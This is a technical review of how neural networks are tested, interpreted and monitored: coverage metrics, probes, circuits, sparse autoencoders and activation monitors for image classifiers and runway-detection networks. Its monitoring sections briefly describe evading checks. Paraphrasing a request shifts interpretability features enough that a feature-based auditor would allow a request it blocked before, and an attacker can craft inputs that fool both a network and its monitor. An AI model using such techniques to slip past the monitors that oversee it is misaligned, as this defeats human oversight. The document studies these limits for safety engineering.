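The simplest form of code coverage counts the lines of a program that ran during the tests. A stricter form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is below 100 m and its landing gear is up. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Only the first should sound the alarm, and each of the others differs from it in one condition.

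Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so if a line never runs during testing, they have missed a test or a requirement, or the line does something nobody asked for.

Coverage and traceability help to show that ordinary code has no unintended behaviour, but neither check transfers to a neural network. The code that runs a network multiplies, adds and applies an activation function in a loop, and a single input is enough to execute nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody derives from requirements. Cofer points out that the nodes, layers and lines of code don't represent traceable design choices either. This leaves open how to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

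### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by counting nodes, or artificial neurons, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. On a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, coverage was 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% for three networks. *DeepXplore* concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage.

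Full coverage can be easy to reach, though. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary test images covered every node of a small digit classifier at a threshold of zero. Test images also covered every node of ResNet20, a deeper network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, although it misclassified 31% of those photographs. For a small taxiing network that reads 8 × 16-pixel runway images, 7,386 test images covered only 68% of the nodes. The remaining nodes might need different images, or no image might activate them.

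Tests can reach full coverage and still miss a fault. The stuck controller, for example, is wrong only when *x* is between 2 and 2.1. A ReLU network can approximate it with a few nodes that switch on close to 2 or 2.1 and stay on for all larger values. A test at *x* = 3 activates all of these nodes, and a test at *x* = −3 activates the node that handles negative values. Together the two tests give 100% coverage, but neither uses an input from the faulty interval.

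Inside the interval, some of those nodes are on and others are off, a combination that occurs nowhere else, so measures that count combinations could catch the fault. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several measures that go beyond single nodes, including combinations of nodes within a layer and paths through several layers. But even a small network has far too many combinations for any test set to cover. Cofer lists a more practical use of combinations, finding ones that guarantee a desirable output. A verifier can check such a guarantee easily because a ReLU network is linear for any fixed combination of on and off nodes.

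Coverage also depends heavily on how engineers define it. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 cuts the digit classifier's coverage from 100% to 24%. Another measure divides each node's range of activations into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The same tests reach 95% with ten sections per node and 60% with a thousand. A network version of MC/DC is based on pairs of tests in which a change in one part of a layer affects the next layer while the rest of the layer stays the same. Its four variants differ in whether a change means a new sign or a new value, and the digit tests' coverage ranges from 6% to 100% across them. An engineer could not use the requirements for a digit classifier to choose among these figures.

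A coverage measure could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage exposed more faults, but the evidence for neuron coverage is discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of two learned agents on the Mountain Car benchmark that found no clear relationship between high neuron coverage and high reward.

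A newer measure, Neural Coverage, drops the thresholds and calculates how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a node activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests that give 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, even though the larger test set can't be less thorough. The designers of Neural Coverage had proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the larger activations come first but 62.5 if the smaller ones do, because all four tests then count. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

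Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it may help a program generate varied tests. They also mention a measure that ignores the network's nodes and counts combinations of features in the test inputs. This measure correlated strongly with the number of faults found, which suggests engineers may learn more by measuring the variety of the inputs than by counting active nodes.

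### Probes, ablation and patching

Coverage records whether a node was active but not what its activity represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The name is recent, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work to the 1980s, when researchers described how networks spread a concept over many nodes.

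A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To find out whether the runway network represents haze, a researcher could record the vector *h* of 384 numbers for many image patches, label each patch as hazy or clear, and fit

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *p* is the predicted probability of haze and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on new images. This matters because a probe with 385 adjustable numbers can usually fit any labels on a few hundred patches, even random ones.

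An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about haze, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, the distance to the runway and the amount of haze, and the later layers use only the distance. A probe would recover the amount of haze perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the output. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

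To get causal evidence, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In ablation, they replace an activation with zero or with its average value. If the output changes, the network was using that activation for that input. But the node may never take the value zero in normal operation, so the result of setting it to zero may be misleading. Ablation can also miss important components. If two nodes carry the same signal and the next layer takes the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing.

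Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, which avoids the arbitrary zero. Suppose the network places a keypoint at pixel 100 in a clear image and at pixel 110 in a hazy image of the same scene. A researcher runs the clear image but copies one layer's activations for a few patches from the hazy run. If the keypoint moves to 108, those activations account for

(108 − 100)/(110 − 100) = 80%

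of the difference. This is causal evidence for these two images, and another pair might give a different answer.

### Sparse dictionaries and circuits

Many nodes respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time can be confusing. A sparse dictionary tries to separate the mixture. It contains many directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, usually far more than the layer has nodes, and writes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

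*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The numbers *f*ᵢ are called features, and most are zero for any given input. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes the features from *h* and then reconstructs *h* from them. Its loss penalises the reconstruction error and, typically, the total size of the features. Researchers or another AI model then label each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

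Such a label is correlational evidence, like the result of a probe. A feature that is active on hazy images may represent haze, low contrast or the airport where most of those images come from. To test what the feature does, researchers add or remove its direction *d*ᵢ while the network runs.

Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. A common method starts with the whole network and replaces the activation of one component at a time with a constant, keeping each replacement if the output stays within a set tolerance. The components that have not been replaced at the end form the circuit.

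| Method | What a positive result shows | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations carry information about a concept | Correlation |
| Ablation or patching | Changing an activation changes the output on the tested inputs | Causal |
| Sparse dictionary | A few directions rebuild most of the activations, and some match recognisable concepts | Correlation, unless researchers also change the features |
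| Circuit discovery | Some components are enough to reproduce the output when the others hold chosen values | Causal |

### Plans and goals inside trained agents

Researchers have used these methods on a few trained agents, including some that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) examines an agent with 1.29 million parameters. Output tests showed that the agent solved more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. It also paced in circles in difficult positions, which looks like a waste of moves.

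Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes that predict the agent's future actions from its internal state. When they used the probes to alter that state, the agent's later moves changed accordingly. This supports the idea that the agent makes plans, and that pacing gives it time to compute them. The network originally accepted only 10 × 10 levels, and they modified it so that it could solve larger ones.

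Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent of the same type square by square. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and another predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions trace a route across the board before the agent follows it, a forecast that a record of past moves does not contain. By writing a different route into the activations, Bush and colleagues could make the agent take a longer path than it would have chosen.

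In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. Output tests can reveal this habit, but they don't show how the network represents its target. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese, and by changing them they could partly control where the agent went. They also found that the network stores its goal redundantly.

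Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon et al., 2025) searched two such models, OpenVLA and π0, for internal directions related to words about speed and direction of motion. Changing the corresponding activations altered how the robots moved, both in simulation and on a physical arm. The word associations therefore predicted how an internal change would affect the robot's motion, which input–output tests can't do.

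These predictions all concern an agent's next moves or its response to an intervention, not its failure rate. To rely on the Sokoban probes as a warning system, for example, an engineer would need to know how often the agent departs from the route they predict, and whether it does so more often in dangerous positions.

### When several explanations fit

A circuit that reproduces all of a network's outputs may not be the only one that does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The first component is *x*₂, the second and third are both *x*₁, the fourth and fifth are both *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂.

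The first component alone is a perfect circuit, because it copies *x*₂. The second and fourth together are also a perfect circuit, because *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) is *x*₂. Both match the network on every possible input, and neither works if any of its components is missing. They describe different mechanisms, but no output test can distinguish them.

Neither circuit contains the third component, yet a fault that flipped this component would flip the network's output. A circuit's components are sufficient to determine the output when the other components hold certain values, but a fault that changes those values may also change the output. An engineer who used either circuit to decide which parts of the network need protection would overlook the third component.

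Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites research in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. It also cites work that trained autoencoders on networks with random weights and found that an automatic measure of interpretability gave their features scores similar to those for trained networks. Convincing labels are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found what the network learned.

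An explanation can also be incomplete. A dictionary might rebuild the runway network's activations almost perfectly on average but omit a direction that matters only in low sun. The average error would not reveal this omission, just as it did not reveal the stuck controller's fault.

### The misery of mechanistic interpretability

Ladner and Althoff turn this worry into a formal argument about language models. They note that researchers usually draw explanations from a replacement network that is easier to interpret, rather than from the large model itself. The replacement may be a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations, or a transcoder, which reproduces what one block of the model computes from its input. The explanation is reliable only if the replacement closely approximates the model, and researchers usually check this on ordinary text, not on inputs chosen to make the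 approximation fail.

They then show that explanations can change even when the meaning of the text stays the same. In their example, someone asks a language model about growing a pathogen, and the most active features relate to "culture" in the biological sense. After a small change in wording, the most active features relate to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would block the first request and allow the second.

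They measured the effect by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase, in models from five families with up to about two billion parameters. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so it is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For the autoencoder on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05, or about two features. The transcoder on GPT-2 kept more of its features, with overlaps of 0.70 for the synonym and 0.38 for the rephrased sentence.

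Ladner and Althoff accept that the model itself may process the paraphrase differently, in which case the features should change. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. A replacement network that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap but explain nothing, so the argument also requires a separate measure of how closely the replacement follows the model.

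For this they use a worst-case error. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations *H* if, for every *h* in *H*,

‖*h* − SAE(*h*)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where SAE(*h*) is the autoencoder's reconstruction and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single number. For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and that of the block it replaces. They join the original and the replacement into one network that outputs the difference, and ask a verifier to bound it. A search for bad inputs shows that the smallest valid δ is at least a certain size, and the verifier proves that it is no larger than another.

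For GPT-2, they found a substantial gap in every layer and a larger one in later layers. Both the lower and upper bounds on the gap rose, so the increase isn't just a result of loose bounds. They consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful to support meaningful interpretations.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained an autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer with the verifier's bounds in the loss. This reduced the certified gap by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14. But the verifier could prove survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which isn't very robust.

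The argument shows that an explanation taken from a replacement network needs its own error bound and that the tested replacements had poor ones, but not that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless. Even with a small bound, an explanation could be incomplete, because the dictionary might have no feature for the hazard that matters. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Chaining them through a whole model would require larger sets of activations, about five times as large for the retrained autoencoder. The figures come from language models and synonyms, so engineers would have to repeat the work for a camera network, using changes such as haze or glare.

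### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use verification to find circuits that closely reproduce the full network's outputs across a whole region of inputs. They use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that, for every input in the region, the outputs of the full network and a candidate circuit differ by no more than a set tolerance. The search removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets this condition.

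They compared this with the usual method, which checks the circuit only on sample images. Each circuit explains a batch of three images, and the region covers every small change to their pixels.

| Network | Components | Average circuit from samples | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average certified circuit | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 nodes | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
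| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold throughout their regions, because the search accepts only circuits that do. The sampled circuits took less than half a second to find on average, but in every network more than half of them failed somewhere in the region. This is strong evidence that working on a few inputs is not enough reason to trust a circuit.

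The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but this can change quickly, as the taxiing results show. That network estimates a quantity used to steer an aircraft along a runway, and the tolerance was 0.92, roughly the network's typical error. With pixel changes of up to 0.005, the average certified circuit needed 6.8 of the eight filters. With changes of up to 0.01, it needed 7.9, so it was faithful but simplified the network very little.

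Hadad and colleagues also let the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network could produce for inputs in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or at their averages. Only 57% of the taxiing circuits found by fixing activations at zero and 63% of those found by using averages passed this test. The certified version passed every time, and its circuits averaged 5.4 filters.

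These networks are small. The digit classifier has about 10,000 parameters, fewer than a single collision-avoidance advisory network. In the other three networks, the search treats each whole filter as one component. The experiments on the taxiing network used only images on which its error was small, so the circuits show how the network succeeds but not what happens when it makes a large error, which a safety engineer would most like to know.

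### From one input to its neighbours

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with much larger models by asking narrower questions. They study attention heads, the transformer components that set how much each part of the input draws on the others. For each part, a head assigns weights that add up to 1. Researchers often describe a head's role by where its largest weight falls on a particular input. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that the largest weight stays in the same place for every small change to the numbers that represent the words.

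Zhang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified heads 1 and 10 in its first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which look for earlier occurrences of the same word. They tested both heads on 60 sentences that repeat a name. On the unchanged sentences, head 10 behaved as described in all 60 cases and head 1 in 36. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, the largest weight provably stayed in place in every case for head 10 but in only 1.7% of cases for head 1.

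These neighbourhoods are tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word. At 0.002, neither head passed for any sentence. Zhang and colleagues also built larger sets that span five paraphrases of a sentence and tried them on BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model. On these larger sets, two heads that had looked equally stable under tiny changes behaved differently.

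The largest model tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. In its second layer, the method certified 41% of cases, while an extensive search found no counterexample in 91%, so the method probably failed to certify many stable cases. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the results aren't strict proofs because the calculation relies on an error term estimated from samples and then multiplied by a safety factor, although 450 checks found no counterexample.

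An attention head that stays stable when the input changes isn't necessarily important. Zhang and colleagues trained a toy model with 1,218 parameters and two heads to detect repeated symbols. One head's attention hardly changed with the input, while the other's shifted to follow the repeated symbol. Choosing by a common measure of sensitivity would keep the stable head and remove the other. Across 20 training runs, choosing by the certified analysis, which favoured the responsive head, gave an average accuracy of 84.5% on inputs chosen to cause errors, compared with 78.5% for the common measure.

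## Can a monitor inside the network catch failures that its outputs hide?

Researchers use probes, dictionaries and circuits to study a network's activations before it enters service. An activation monitor works while the network is running. It compares the activations for each new input with those from the training data, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

The main argument for looking inside is that a network's outputs can seem normal when it has no basis for them. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns its scores *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

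*p*ᵢ = e^(*o*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*o*ⱼ).

A network that has learned only cats and dogs must still give those two classes scores that add up to 1 when it receives a picture of a frog. The larger score, which engineers often read as the network's confidence, can therefore be high even though both answers are wrong. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, trained a network on three classes of clothing images. When they showed it a fourth class, its outputs clustered in the same places as its outputs for the first three, often with one class scoring close to 1.

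### Patterns, boxes and distances

To build a monitor, engineers choose a layer, run the training data through the trained network and record the activations. They usually keep a separate record for each class and leave out inputs the network misclassifies. They then need a rule for how far new activations may differ from the recorded ones.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each ReLU node is on or off. With three nodes, a training image might give the pattern 001. A monitor with a tolerance of one also accepts 101, 011 and 000, which each differ from 001 in one place. The monitor stores the accepted patterns in a compact structure that can handle about 200 nodes in practice, so in larger layers it tracks only the nodes that affect the output most.

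Henzinger and colleagues stored ranges of node values instead. In their worked example, which uses a layer with two nodes, the training inputs for one class give values between 0 and 0.04 at the first node and between 0.27 and 0.39 at the second. These ranges form a rectangle, or a box in higher dimensions. If the network assigns a new input to this class and the values are 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the answer. If they are 0.02 and 0.48, it raises an alarm. A single box can enclose a lot of empty space, so the program first clusters the training activations and puts a box around each cluster.

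Another option is to measure how far the new activation vector *h* lies from the average training vector μ. The Mahalanobis distance *D* allows for how the activations normally vary:

*D*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ),

where the matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two nodes both range from 0 to 1 in training but always rise and fall together. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 lie inside the box, but their Mahalanobis distance is large because that combination never occurred.

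### What the first monitors caught

Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. For 10,000 images, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Places in which a pattern may differ | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of all 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

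With a wider tolerance, each alarm was more likely to indicate an error by the network, but the monitor missed most of the errors. In a second test, on stop signs, 54.54% of the alarms at a tolerance of three corresponded to errors. The percentages fit a test of about 240 images, which would mean six errors in 11 alarms, too few for a reliable estimate.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm proves that the training data contained no similar pattern. They are right, but an alarm doesn't prove that the network's answer is wrong. At every setting, the network's answer was correct for most of the digits that raised an alarm.

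Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image datasets and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. Alarms based on a softmax threshold worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. The box monitor took less than a millisecond per image, while the on–off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 nodes. In one digit experiment, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the box monitor accepts a novel input whose activations fall inside a box, and suggest running another kind of detector alongside it. They tried combining the boxes with a softmax threshold but found no combination that was clearly better.

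### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it detects inputs outside that scope. Most researchers instead judge monitors by whether they detect inputs unlike the training data. These criteria differ because a network can get many unfamiliar inputs right, though not those from a class it has never learned.

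The two goals can conflict. In one of their examples, a classifier is 93.7% accurate on ordinary photographs and 80.4% accurate on brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. If it accepted every ordinary photograph, it would also miss the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Even when all the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on altered images and on images designed to mislead the network.

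They also compared six real monitors, two based on the last layer's activations and four on the outputs, in 54 scenarios. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors, although this wasn't apparent from how well it detected unfamiliar images. A simple version of it caught 75% of errors on average, or 77% when they built it without the training images that the network misclassified. In both cases, about 68% of its alarms were genuine, but the tests contained far more unusual images than a system would normally encounter in service.

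*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* adopts the same distinction and adds a third kind of monitor, which checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions. It treats the three as complementary, because a network can fail on an ordinary image in permitted weather.

### Competing with the network's own confidence

An internal monitor is worth having only if it catches errors that a cheaper check on the outputs would miss. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared both kinds on several image collections. Their measure is the error rate among the images that a monitor accepts, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. These are some of the results for a vision transformer:

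| Test images | Largest softmax value | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, same source as the training data | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Familiar categories, new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Small photographs with blur, noise and other damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| House numbers, with digits missing from training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

Lower figures are better, so the internal distance helped only with the new digits. None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax across the whole range of tests. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly reports that no method, including scores based on intermediate layers, consistently beat the softmax on medical images.

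Jaeger and colleagues found that computing softmax confidence in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high values to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank them. In one test, this rounding lowered AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error, from 0.95 to 0.86. A poorly programmed softmax check could therefore make an internal monitor compared against it look better than it is.

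The best monitor also depends on the images. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), boxes worked best on traffic signs and an adjusted softmax score on small photographs. *Monitizer* (2024) tested four monitors and found that only the one based on Gaussian distributions of activations reliably detected inverted images. The choice of layer matters too. Henzinger and colleagues monitored layers near the output, but *TRIM* (2026) reports that early layers are more informative in networks that detect objects with lidar.

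These comparisons don't rule out internal monitors for particular tasks, but engineers can't assume that one will detect failures better than an output monitor. They have to compare the two on their own network.

### Content and style in the runway network

The runway network that Valentin and colleagues trained is a good subject for an internal monitor, because very little computation happens after the patch vectors. For keypoint *k*, the network multiplies each patch vector *z*ₚ by a learned vector *w*ₖ, applies a softmax across the patches to get weights αₚₖ, and outputs the weighted average of the patch centres *c*ₚ:

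keypoint *k* = Σ αₚₖ *c*ₚ.

This last stage has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, so nearly all the work of finding the runway must take place earlier.

The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. Valentin and colleagues trained two versions of the network, five times each. One started from a network already trained on a large collection of general images, and the other from random weights.

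They then fitted a sparse dictionary of 512 directions, with at most eight active in any vector. It accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors. They tried to separate directions that describe the runway scene from those that describe the look of a particular source. For each direction, they calculated the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. A direction active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches scores 0.07, while one active in 30%, 2%, 1% and 1% scores about 1.5. They called the half of the directions with the lowest scores contentful and the other half stylistic.

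In a slightly curated selection, the contentful directions were most active on runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while the stylistic ones were most active on rendering artefacts and background textures. To measure how much the output depends on each direction *d*ⱼ, they calculated

reliance = ‖*Wd*ⱼ‖ × (average of |*x*ⱼ|),

where *W* contains the four learned vectors *w*ₖ and *x*ⱼ is the amount of the direction in a patch.

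| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Share of reliance on contentful directions | 81.7% | 79.8% |

### Testing the reliance score

Valentin and colleagues suggest that both versions do well on the test images because they rely mostly on content. But the version trained from scratch has a mean test error about 70% larger, while the two versions' reliance scores are statistically indistinguishable. They accept that the score can't explain the difference in error. An assessor who saw only the reliance scores couldn't tell which version to install. The score might still predict how well the network performs on a fifth source of images, but Valentin and colleagues didn't test that.

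Because the split is at the median, half of the directions count as contentful whatever the network has learned. The method may also favour a high score, because a direction that is active in many patches tends to have high reliance and its activity probably varies proportionally less between sources. The contentful half could then receive most of the reliance even if the vectors *w*ₖ were random. Repeating the calculation with random vectors would show how much of the 82% comes from this effect.

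High reliance doesn't always mean a large effect, either. If haze adds the same amount of one direction to every patch, every patch's score changes equally, so the softmax weights and the keypoints stay the same. The formula still counts that direction. Ablation would measure the effect directly, but Valentin and colleagues leave it to future work.

They also point out that the four sources may share a flaw. If all the images have clear skies, a direction that depends on clear skies would count as contentful. This is the same problem as with the bear classifier and the snow. A stability test across sources can't detect a false cue that every source contains.

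Another weakness is that they fitted the dictionary on the test images, so the later results don't come from images that were new to the whole method. Overfitting is probably slight, because there were about 237,000 vectors for 512 directions.

### The out-of-model-scope detector

Valentin and colleagues use the dictionary to build a monitor. They call an input out of model scope if the network's representation lacks the contentful features that the output relies on. Guérin and colleagues instead defined an input as out of scope if the network gets it wrong.

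The detector averages an image's patch vectors, using the same weights αₚₖ as the output, and breaks the result down into at most eight directions. It sets *a*ⱼ to 1 if direction *j* is present and to 0 otherwise, then calculates the probability that the image is in scope:

*p* = σ(*b* + Σ βⱼ*a*ⱼ), with *b* ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0,

where σ is the same function as in the haze probe. With no useful direction present, *p* is at most one half, and each direction that appears can only raise it. Training penalises the sum of the βⱼ, which sets most of them to zero. At one setting, about 34 of the 512 directions remained, and 78% of those were contentful.

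The detector reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scored a random image with a runway above a random image without one 96% of the time. The images without runways were made by cropping the same pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The test therefore measures whether the detector can tell that a runway is present, which would be useful if an earlier component cropped the camera image in the wrong place.

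It doesn't show whether the detector gives a warning when the runway is visible but a keypoint is ten pixels off. The ordinary test images could have helped answer this, because a minority of them have errors large enough to pull the mean to more than twice the median. If those images had received low scores, the case for the detector would be much stronger.

Valentin and colleagues also didn't compare the detector with any check on the outputs, although one was available for the same task. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which Valentin co-wrote, adapts a test that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Four keypoints supply eight coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no combination of position and orientation fits all eight coordinates well, at least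 one keypoint must be wrong. Keypoints from a crop without a runway might often fail this test. An even simpler check would measure how widely the weights αₚₖ are spread over the image.

If either check separated the crops equally well, the internal detector would not improve detection on this benchmark. It could still help with diagnosis, since it shows which familiar features are missing, and a reviewer can inspect the patches that activate them. It might also catch errors that the other checks miss. The 2025 paper warns that a network's predicted uncertainty is inaccurate in abnormal conditions, and the geometric test can miss an error that shifts all four keypoints together. So far, nobody has shown that the detector catches those errors.

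### How many alarms would be genuine?

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that most monitors in research produce a continuous score. Engineers have to choose a threshold before such a monitor can raise an alarm. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can overstate how well a monitor would perform in use. If the scores for images with and without runways followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean catching about 80% of the images without runways at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Catching 95% of them at the same false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.99.

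Suppose engineers run this better monitor on a million images, and one image in 10,000 gives the network no proper basis for its output. The monitor catches 95 of these 100 unsupported images, but it also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995 images. Only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 10,500.

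The same calculation applies to the digit monitor. At its widest tolerance, 19 of 60 alarms were genuine because the network misclassified more than one image in 100. If the network misclassified only one image in 10,000 and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 260 would be genuine.

If a landing camera supplies ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could require three alarms in a row. If the images were independent, this would cut false alarms to one in 8,000 sets of three images. But successive images from one landing aren't independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

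The monitor also misses five of the 100 unsupported images, or one in 200,000 of all images. This reduction may be useful, but it is far too small to meet an aviation target without other protection.

### Inputs that fool both the network and the monitor

An activation monitor depends on the same image as the network and on every layer before the one it reads. If those layers turn two different images into the same activations, the monitor can't distinguish them. A second network with its own camera wouldn't share this weakness, though it might share others.

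The detector would probably not raise an alarm if the network picked the wrong parallel runway. About 64% of the runway images come from airports with parallel runways, so Valentin and colleagues paint a coloured mark in one corner of an image to show the network which runway to find. If the network picks the wrong one, its representation still contains runway edges and markings, and the detector ignores the patch with the coloured mark.

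The detector also cannot use any direction as direct evidence against an image. A direction that represents thick haze can lower the score only by taking one of the eight places from a more useful direction.

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for a change to the image that moves the keypoints while keeping the activations within the monitor's limits. Guérin and colleagues included three standard attacks in their tests, but those attacks targeted only the classifier. Good results against them would be weak evidence of protection from an attacker who also targets the monitor.

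### What to do after an alarm

An alarm warns that an estimate may be wrong but doesn't supply a better one. How many false alarms engineers can tolerate depends on how the system responds. If it discards one camera image and relies on motion sensors for a tenth of a second, a 5% false-alarm rate may do little harm, even if only one alarm in 530 is genuine. But if every alarm makes the aircraft abandon its landing, the same rate would make the system useless.

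Engineers could therefore have the system discard each unacceptable image immediately, but make the aircraft climb away only after a set time without an acceptable one. They would have to calculate that time from how quickly the position error can grow and how much room the aircraft has, just as they calculate when a guard has to intervene.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) looks for responses between ignoring a bad estimate and stopping the vehicle. It starts from a controller that, with perfect perception, would keep the plant within a given set of safe states. The task is to find a new controller that stays safe with the imperfect network and changes the original behaviour as little as possible. The requirement to minimise changes rules out always braking, although the paper acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to measure them.

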